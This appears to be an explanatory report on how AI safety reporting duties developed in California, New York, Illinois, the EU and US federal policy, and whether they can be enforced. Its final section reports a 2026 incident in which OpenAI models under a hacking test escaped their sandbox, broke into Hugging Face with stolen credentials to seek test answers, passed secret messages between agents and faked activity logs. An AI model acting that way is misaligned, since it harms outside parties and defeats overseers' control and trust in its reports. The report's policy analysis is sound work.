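Government guidance and company promises preceded the legal duty to publish a safety framework. In 2023 the UK government issued guidance on "responsible capability scaling", meaning matching safeguards to a model's abilities. *Responsible Scaling*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, assessed Anthropic's policy against that guidance and recommended that companies define risk thresholds that others could verify. In Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks with thresholds, but each company still set its own thresholds.

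California's legislature passed S.B. 53 in September 2025. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), the legislature found that the major developers had already established frameworks "as an industry best practice", but that some developers' reporting was not consistent or sufficient enough to protect the public. It concluded that reporting had to become mandatory. Christiano had envisioned voluntary practice being used in much this way.

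The July draft of SB 53, summarized in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), required a company to publish a protocol describing its practices "in specific detail". The final law omits those words but adds a requirement that the company comply with what it publishes.

The addition makes a company's own promises enforceable, which also gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises in its framework to run a particular biology test before every release, and another promises only "appropriate" testing. If both skip the test, the first has clearly broken the law, but the second can argue that it has not. The state could respond that the second framework is too vague to meet the law's requirements, but that case would be harder to win.

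### What California requires

S.B. 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). It covers "frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

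The compute threshold may exclude some very capable models, because a developer that trains a strong model efficiently enough can stay below it. As of May 2026, CSIS found only three models above the threshold in estimates by the research group Epoch AI: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. These are outside estimates, so the true number may differ. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, though only the legislature can change them.

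A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces risks, protects unreleased model weights and uses outside assessors. The law concerns catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with certain weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

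The company must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A company could still withdraw a promise to pause development, as Anthropic did in February 2026, but it would have to explain why.

When any frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report, so a company that already publishes good ones may have to change little.

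Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, every three months unless they choose another reasonable schedule. These summaries matter because a company may use a powerful model for its own research long before it sells access. But the summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, so competitors and researchers cannot use them for comparison.

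All frontier developers have to report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must notify an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Somebody gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
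- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behavior don't count.

A company whose model weights are stolen has to report the theft under the first heading only if someone gets hurt. But the report may be most useful before anyone has used the model to do harm.

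The whistleblower provisions protect employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or created a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a punishment, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action without the report.

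The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk and failing to follow the company's own framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish short transparency reports, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

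### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had enacted S.B. 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition of amendments that brought it much closer to the California law, including the same compute and revenue thresholds. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

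New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, giving companies 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury. But the amended act has no whistleblower protections of its own, although the original bill did. CSIS considers this a missed opportunity, because such protections cost little and can give early warning of problems.

Illinois followed with S.B. 315, which requires large developers to have an outside audit every year. California and New York only require a company to disclose how it uses outside assessors. In Illinois, auditors have to write a report and identify failures to comply, and they can face penalties themselves. CSIS worries that this could discourage independent researchers from entering a field that is still small. A compliance audit can also show only whether a company followed its own framework, so a company with an undemanding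 framework may pass easily.

### Binding duties and a voluntary code in Europe

The EU's binding law, the AI Act, does not contain the framework clause. It requires companies that provide general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. If a model took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the California threshold, the company must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. In May 2026, CSIS counted about 15 models between the two thresholds. The European AI Office can also designate a smaller model for these extra duties if it poses a similar risk.

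The AI Act gives little detail on how companies should carry out these duties. The details are in the Code of Practice, which companies can choose to sign. Signatories promise to write and follow a safety framework, and to report incidents to the AI Office within two to 15 days, depending on severity. For example, they have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days to report a death. The code also covers risks that the American state laws leave out, such as large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

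A company that breaks the code can be fined only if the AI Office finds that it has breached the act itself. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that refuse to sign the code have the same legal duties. This arrangement lets officials and companies update technical details without new legislation, but it leaves the binding text open to dispute. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the reporting duty depends on a single definition whose scope is uncertain.

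| | California S.B. 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois S.B. 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Required by law | Required by law | Required by law | Promised by signatories |
| Usual incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days | 2 to 15 days |
| Outside checks | Company discloses its use of them | Company discloses its use of them | Yearly audit | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
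| Whistleblowers | Protects staff in risk roles | No protections of its own | Has protections | Separate EU directive protects them |

The EU code requires outside evaluation, with fairly broad exceptions. A company can skip the evaluation if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if the company cannot find a suitable evaluator. Companies objected that the requirement went beyond the AI Act. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the groups that drafted the code, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

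South Korea took a different approach in its AI Basic Act, which came into force in January 2026. Developers of systems above a compute threshold, which a government decree set at 10^26 operations, must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and prepare to respond to accidents. They must submit the results to the science ministry but have no general duty to publish a framework. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which is negligible for a large developer, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

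### What dropped out on the way

California's earlier bill, S.B. 1047, would have required much more than disclosure. A developer would have had to be able to shut its model down completely, hire an outside auditor, and not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state board would have issued guidance and updated the rules on which models were covered. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check whether customers were training such models.

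Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047 in September 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then appointed a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for S.B. 53. The new bill used the same compute threshold, and amendments later added a revenue threshold, so it did not resolve his objection about narrow coverage. The burden on developers probably mattered more to his decision than he indicated in his veto message.

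Lawmakers weakened S.B. 53 between July and September 2025. In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a yearly outside audit, to begin in 2030 so that enough qualified auditors would exist by then. The September version of the committee's *SB 53* (2025) lists the audit among the provisions that lawmakers had removed "to address opposition concerns".

| | S.B. 1047, vetoed | S.B. 53 after the July changes | S.B. 53 as signed |
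|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a very dangerous model | Prohibited if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with published reasons | Allowed |
| Outside audit | Required | Yearly from 2030 | Not required |
| Who could update its coverage | A state board | The attorney general | Only the legislature |
| Contractors who report problems | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

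S.B. 1047 would have allowed much larger penalties than S.B. 53, although the two are not exactly comparable because penalties under S.B. 1047 depended on actual harm or an imminent danger to the public. If a model cost $1 billion in computing to train, the first penalty under S.B. 1047 could have reached $100 million. The maximum under S.B. 53 is 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of the smallest developer that counts as "large."

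Smaller changes also removed useful information. The July draft would have required companies to publish their assessments of risk from internal use, which are now confidential, and to report any theft of model weights, whether or not anybody was hurt. Companies would also have had to disclose how much access they gave outside evaluators before release and whether they restricted what those evaluators could say. The draft would not have banned such restrictions, and none of the frameworks that SaferAI examined ruled them out.

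### Who wanted the law

Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored S.B. 53. Labor unions, children's groups and AI safety organizations supported it. Anthropic was the only frontier developer among the registered supporters, and no frontier developer was listed as an opponent. Trade associations made most of the industry's public arguments.

Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed. It argued that without a law, competition might push labs to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. Anthropic may well have believed this, but like the companies that backed California's climate reporting law, it also stood to gain from a rule that would cost its rivals more.

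The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade groups TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless lawmakers amended it further. They objected to the reports on internal use and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. They also argued that the law should target risky models instead of large companies, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The governor's experts had made a similar point about company size, so the objection had substance, though a law that followed it could have covered many more companies.

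The California Senate passed an early version of SB 53 by 37 votes to 0. It approved the final text 29 to 8 on September 13, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

### Did voluntary practice set a limit?

The overlap between the Seoul commitments and the later laws could mean that companies gave lawmakers a template or limited what lawmakers could get.

There is strong evidence that company frameworks served as a template for state and EU rules. California's legislature cited the frameworks as a reason for its law and accepted existing system cards as transparency reports. Many people also worked on more than one of the texts. Bengio supported S.B. 1047 before helping to draft the EU code, and the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani worked on both the code and the California experts' report. CSIS therefore says the texts evolved together, as governments and companies influenced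 each other.

There is also some support for the idea that industry practice limits what becomes law. CSIS observes that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones resembling industry practice passed. It also suggests that the final version of S.B. 53 had a "lock-in effect", because New York and a pending Massachusetts bill quickly moved toward it. However, that effect came from an existing law, not directly from companies' voluntary practices.

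Voluntary practice did not set a firm limit on what the laws require. California added whistleblower protections, which the Seoul commitments lack, and Illinois required audits even after California and New York had dropped them. On one important point, the laws require less than the companies had already promised. Neither California nor New York turned the Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous into a general prohibition, and New York lawmakers removed such a prohibition from an earlier version of the RAISE Act.

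Companies may accept a stronger promise when nobody can enforce it. Industry opposition and a possible veto therefore seem to have limited what lawmakers could make binding. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) describes the same pattern in AI legislation more widely, with governors vetoing or otherwise derailing broad bills they considered too burdensome and state lawmakers coming back with narrower ones.

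Some people also prefer modest rules on their merits. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, gives a similar rationale for S.B. 53, in which the state trusts companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. This approach seems sensible for a technology that nobody fully understands, but California removed the audits, so the law relies much more on trusting companies than on checking their claims.

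### The 2023 dispute, three years later

Christiano was right that company policies would be compatible with regulation. California passed a law two years after the first framework appeared and used existing practice to justify it. It is harder to establish whether the frameworks made the law more likely, because lawmakers had other reasons to act and nobody can observe what they would have done if companies had never published frameworks.

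Campos was largely right about the law's content. S.B. 53 sets no acceptable level of risk, and each company still chooses its own thresholds. He was less accurate about how the law would come about, because he expected the labs to push for a weak one. Anthropic was the only lab to support S.B. 53 formally, and the main trade groups opposed even the weakened version.

The evidence so far is mixed on the commenter's hope that an early law would make a better one easier. New York weakened its bill to match California's, but Illinois added the audits that California had removed. One stronger law within a year is some evidence that stronger laws can follow a weak one. It does not show that legislatures can keep up with the models. The first yearly review of S.B. 53's definitions is not due until January 2027, more than three years after Campos warned that there might be too little time for gradual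 improvement.

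## How US federal policy moved between voluntary and compulsory oversight

The federal government required AI companies to report on their most powerful models almost two years before California did, but the requirement lasted less than 15 months. President Joe Biden created it with Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, three months after the first White House commitments. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents power over industries important to national defense. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the security of the model's weights and the results of adversarial tests. California later used the same compute threshold.

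In September 2024 the department proposed to make the reports quarterly, but never issued a final rule. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office.

The 2024 election is the obvious cause of this reversal. The Republican platform had promised to repeal the order, and there had been little time to judge whether the reports were useful. No statute required the reports, so Trump could end them on his own. CSIS describes the new administration as focused on winning the AI race, particularly against China, and on removing rules it considered burdensome.

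The government's voluntary arrangements lasted longer than its compulsory one. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, test their models before and after release. The Trump administration kept the institute, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and continued the testing. The agreements were voluntary, so the administration had little reason to cancel them.

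### The campaign against state laws

With the federal duty gone, compulsory reporting depended on the states, and the administration and its allies in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 House Republicans passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the ban "too blunt" and urged Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and plans for reducing risk, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

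Trump then signed an order in December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, so the California and New York laws remained valid. But the order let the White House pressure state legislators. The White House soon declared itself "categorically opposed" to a transparency bill in Utah, although a Republican had sponsored the bill and its requirements were fairly light (Transformer, *The White House’s risky war on the Utah AI bill*).

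### Mythos and the voluntary reviews of June 2026

Federal policy began to change direction in the spring of 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to selected organizations. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that by late May the administration was renegotiating an order on advanced AI. The order, which Trump signed in early June, set up a framework for the government to review models before release if their developers agreed.

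Federal review of frontier models may be less voluntary in practice than in law. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues that the White House ultimately decides which models companies can release, through executive orders and export control directives. A company could therefore decline a review and still face a government order about the same model. The think tank also points out that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for it to assess models systematically. Under this arrangement, officials have considerable power over companies, but the public does not learn what standard they apply or what they find.

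Trump's June order was legally a smaller step than Biden's because it created no general duty to report. But it was meant to have models reviewed before release, whereas companies could satisfy much of Biden's order by sending information.

### Is the auditor deadline legally binding?

In December 2026, news reports said that the White House had set a deadline for AI companies to hire outside safety auditors. The deadline came from the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, a task force of administration officials chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force formally adopted its charter in October.

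The deadlines come from an accord that Trump and six companies signed on September 29: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The original text had no dates. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies agreed in December to do the following:

| By | Each company's promise |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
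| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These promises are not legally binding. Stan reports that they remain voluntary, and Semafor called the accord "nonbinding" in a passage quoted by Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is no penalty for missing a deadline. A company could also meet the auditor deadline without producing any findings, because the accord sets no date for the auditors to finish their work. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the White House, Seoul and EU commitments, are not among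 the six companies.

The dates are still an improvement, because outsiders can see in January whether a company has hired an auditor. The companies also have reason to stay on good terms with officials who can interfere with their releases. But this power also makes it harder to tell whether the government is overseeing the companies fairly. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the White House had asked officials at the Commerce Department's standards center to report to it informally, which raised concerns about their independence. The center has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

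### Four attempts at a federal statute

Congress has considered several bills that would replace these promises with legal duties but has passed none. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that no AI bill had reached the House floor.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June, days after Trump's order on voluntary reviews. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's rules for frontier models closely tracked the laws in California, New York and Illinois. But the draft's penalties were much larger, at up to $1 million per violation per day, whereas IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* puts the states' caps at $1 million to $3 million. A company that illegally withheld an incident report for 30 days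 could face a federal fine of up to $30 million.

The draft also went further than Illinois's compliance audits. It would require each large developer to hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by CAISI. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act Section-by-Section Summary*, the verifier would check both whether the company followed its framework and whether the framework reduced catastrophic risk enough.

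In July the same two sponsors introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) sets out three levels of duty. Any developer above 10^26 operations would publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. A "large" developer would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit, and a "very large" one would need a licensed verifier as well.

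To count as large, a company must have revenue above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development, measured over three years. The thresholds for the top level are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Because of the revenue test, a lab that spent $3 billion on a powerful model but had not started selling anything would be exempt from the framework and audit requirements, even though its model could be as dangerous as a competitor's.

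The FRONTIER Act's definition of an incident is usefully broader than California's. According to the summary, it includes unauthorized access to model weights and loss of control over a model, even if no one is hurt. The Act's test for acceptable risk is much less precise, and the summary gives no numerical limit. A company's safeguards must ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very profitable or medically useful model might justify a high level of danger.

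The July bill would also let the commerce secretary restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier that found such a risk would have 72 hours to refer the case. The secretary could then issue a temporary order lasting up to 45 days, followed by a final order of up to 90 days. Renewing the final order would require a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would bear the burden of proof. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

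Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, and Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act the next day. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, rank the SAFE AI Act as the strongest bill. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use, and require models to meet government safety standards. It would also let CAISI limit how quickly companies increase their models' capabilities. The MONITOR Act would require a license before an advanced model's release, but independent verifiers would do the testing.

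Here is how the four compare on the five tests of an enforceable rule, with a sixth row for their effect on state law.

| | Great American AI Act, June draft | FRONTIER Act, July version | SAFE AI Act, December draft | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report? | All frontier developers; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Developers above 10^26 operations; more duties with size | Frontier developers | Developers of advanced models |
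| What? | Frameworks, model reports, incidents | Same, plus risks from internal use | Frameworks, incidents and other safety information | Information for evaluation and licensing |
| To whom? | CAISI; states may opt in | New Commerce official; states may opt in | Commerce Department | Commerce Department |
| Who checks? | Licensed verifiers | Auditors; licensed verifiers for the largest companies | Government evaluators | Independent verifiers |
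| What follows a breach? | Up to $1 million a day; injunctions | Up to $1 million a day; $10 million for defying emergency orders | Civil penalties; power to block release | Power to withhold approval |
| Overrides state law? | Yes, for three years | Yes | No, states may go further | Not if the state law is stronger |

The SAFE AI Act would provide the most direct checks, because government evaluators would not depend on the company for their fees. The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of the Act's provisions would take effect only after 18 months, according to Hashim and colleagues. If Congress passed it in January 2027, most duties would begin in July 2028.

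### The trade over state laws

The June draft would have imposed federal duties in exchange for overriding state laws. For three years, states could not have enforced laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models, but could still have regulated how people use them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. The federal reporting and audit duties would also have expired after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Federal reporting would therefore have ended unless a later Congress renewed it.

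The July FRONTIER Act would override state law in a narrower area, barring states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside verification or incident reporting. According to the sponsors' summary, the bill targets the California, New York and Illinois laws but would preserve state laws on subjects such as the protection of minors.

Supporters argued that companies should follow one national standard. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters called the alternative a "fifty-state patchwork". The concern is reasonable, but the three state laws are similar enough that a company can reuse much of its compliance work from one state to the next. Preemption would also prevent a state from going further than the others, as Illinois did with audits.

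Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that campaigns for AI regulation, objected to the override and to the lack of a channel for whistleblowers to report violations in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. The June draft had protected whistleblowers, so the revised bill was weaker on this point.

By December the politics of preemption had changed. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, from November, no longer overrides stronger state laws, and the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act do not override them either. Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act's requirements "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But Obernolte has not formally joined the new version of FRONTIER, so dropping preemption may have lost it Republican support. Maloy is the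 only Republican sponsor of the three bills.

### What the companies ask for

OpenAI wants national rules that depend on what a model can do. That could avoid a problem with the FRONTIER Act's thresholds, which officials could raise by regulation but not lower, even if developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power. But someone would have to test a model's capabilities before knowing which rules applied to it.

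In June OpenAI proposed a mandatory federal evaluation before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that the evaluator, CAISI, could not block a model, and that the developer could release it if the evaluation missed a deadline. If five labs each submitted one model a month and CAISI could finish only two evaluations in that time, the labs could legally release the other three models without a completed evaluation. The proposal would also have overridden state rules.

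Anthropic's position seems to have changed during the autumn. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and warned that it could forestall stronger regulation. Hashim also thought the bill might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

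Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed much more, including compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These measures would constrain Anthropic, which makes the proposal more credible than a request for rules the company already follows. But an essay commits the company to much less than draft legislation does, so its lobbying on the new bills will be better evidence of what it wants.

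### Would federal rules protect the largest companies?

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's proposal "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture means an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. In AI, the worry is that established labs will support expensive requirements because smaller competitors cannot afford them.

If an outside audit cost $10 million a year, that would be 0.2 percent of revenue for a company earning $5 billion, but 20 percent for one earning $50 million. Requiring the same audit of both could therefore give the larger company an advantage.

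The usual reply to the cost objection is to exempt smaller companies, and the FRONTIER Act largely does this. The LessWrong article *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* estimates that the bill's top level would cover roughly five companies. A startup with $50 million in revenue would not need an audit unless it had also spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The objection is therefore weak against this bill, but it could grow stronger if standards written for the largest labs spread to other companies.

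Exemptions do less to reduce the risk that large companies will influence the standards. The FRONTIER Act would have frameworks incorporate widely accepted industry practices, which the established labs largely created. Verifiers might also avoid harsh judgments if a handful of labs provided most of their income. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* defends the system on the grounds that licensed verifiers can update their methods as AI changes, while the government controls licensing. The bill calls for yearly reports on whether verifiers remain independent of the industry, which should help Congress notice capture but would not prevent it.

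Another objection is that federal law would protect large companies by being too lenient. In Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the June draft replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling" and required less oversight than existing state laws. Her claim about weaker oversight is doubtful for frontier safety, since the draft had larger fines than the state laws and stronger outside checks than those in California or New York. Her concern about the ceiling is more persuasive, because states would have lost the power to add requirements when new dangers appeared.

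### What caused each turn

A change of president explains the reversal of 2025, but the same president was in office when federal policy began to tighten again in 2026. The growing capability of AI models best explains the early part of that tightening. Mythos appeared in April, and both Trump's order and the first Obernolte-Trahan draft followed in June. According to LawAI, Trahan said that Mythos's cyber capabilities led her to back the bill. State laws probably contributed too, since the draft offered companies relief from them in exchange for federal oversight.

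That first draft came out about seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so the summer's incidents cannot explain it. But they did give lawmakers a reason to demand more, and Jacobs and Beyer both cited incidents when they presented the outline of the SAFE AI Act. A coalition letter to senators, published by ARI (2026) on September 16, said that recent incidents and whistleblower accounts required binding federal standards. The letter called companies' voluntary transparency a step forward, but said it reached "only as far as tech companies will allow".

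Some of that evidence came from the companies' own reports, so voluntary disclosure helped make the case for compulsory rules, mainly by exposing failures rather than by showing that self-regulation worked. This may discourage other companies from publishing unflattering reports unless a law requires all of them to.

The November 2026 elections are a plausible cause of the change on preemption, since Democrats won both houses of Congress and the revised FRONTIER Act came out the same month. But the incidents had already strengthened opposition to weakening state laws, and the September letter included a request that Congress preserve them, so the timing fits either explanation. AI also seems to have decided few votes outside some local contests, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). The new majorities can bring these bills to a vote, but the bills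 would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

Companies published safety frameworks throughout both changes in federal policy, so these voluntary frameworks cannot explain why policy changed direction when it did, but they do help explain what the bills contain. Frameworks appeared first in company policies, then in state laws, and then in the federal drafts. Outside evaluation may be moving from voluntary practice into law in the same way. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and wanted a law to require them everywhere. Anthropic and OpenAI have since let METR inside by agreement, and the SAFE AI Act would give government evaluators a right to enter.

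## Whether the new AI reporting duties can be enforced

The federal bills are still proposals, so American developers' enforceable duties come mainly from state and EU law. California's S.B. 53 has been in force since January 2026, longer than the other state laws. So far, its reach has depended heavily on how it defines a model and an incident.

### Which models California's law covers

S.B. 53's threshold of 10^26 operations applies to the total of a model's original training and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Suppose a company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning before release. The total is 9 × 10^25, so the law does not cover the model. If a later update uses another 2 × 10^25 operations, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the law covers the updated version.

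Many of the best models fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relayed a clarification that the figures include reinforcement learning. Anthropic therefore seems to count compute much as the statute does.

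How this affects Anthropic depends on the difference between a covered developer and a covered model. Under the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company becomes a frontier developer when it has trained or started to train a single model above the threshold. Most of the company's duties apply only to its models above that threshold.

| Duty of a large frontier developer | Models above 10^26 | Its other models |
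|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Must cover them | May leave them out |
| Transparency report at release | Required | Not required |
| Critical safety incidents | Must report within 15 days | Encouraged to report |
| Whistleblower protection | Applies | Applies |

A commenter in the LessWrong thread guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations. If so, Anthropic has the full set of duties for those models, but any system card it publishes for a smaller Claude model is still voluntary. A company that never crosses the threshold has no duties under the law, however capable its models are.

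Outsiders have trouble checking whether a model is above the training compute threshold. Labs usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, and the transparency report does not have to include it. CSIS had to rely on outside estimates when it counted three models above the threshold, and Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high. The statute does direct California's Department of Technology, which recommends changes to the threshold, to aim for definitions that people other than the developer can verify.

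Anthropic wants a lower threshold. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company called 10^26 a starting point when it supported S.B. 53, and that since June it has recommended 10^25, the EU's figure, for large developers, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. The proposal deserves to be taken fairly seriously because Anthropic expects it to bind the company more tightly than most of its rivals.

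A lower threshold would also go out of date. If developers needed a third as much computing each year to reach the same ability, a model that took 10^26 operations in 2026 would take about 10^25 two years later. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* points out that a fixed threshold misses efficient new models while still catching older, less efficient ones. Only the legislature can change California's threshold, so the state could easily fall behind.

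### The Hugging Face break-in

S.B. 53's incident rules had their first serious test in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The test environment could reach the internet only through an internal service that fetched software packages, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models exploited an unknown flaw in that service, then moved through OpenAI's research network to a computer with internet access.

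OpenAI's models then reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test and broke into its systems, partly by using stolen credentials. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions. Hugging Face detected and stopped it without OpenAI's help and disclosed it on July 16, five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

In late August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published an investigation based on access OpenAI gave them. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that about 1,200 AI agents found a message board where agents left each other secret messages, and that 700 joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

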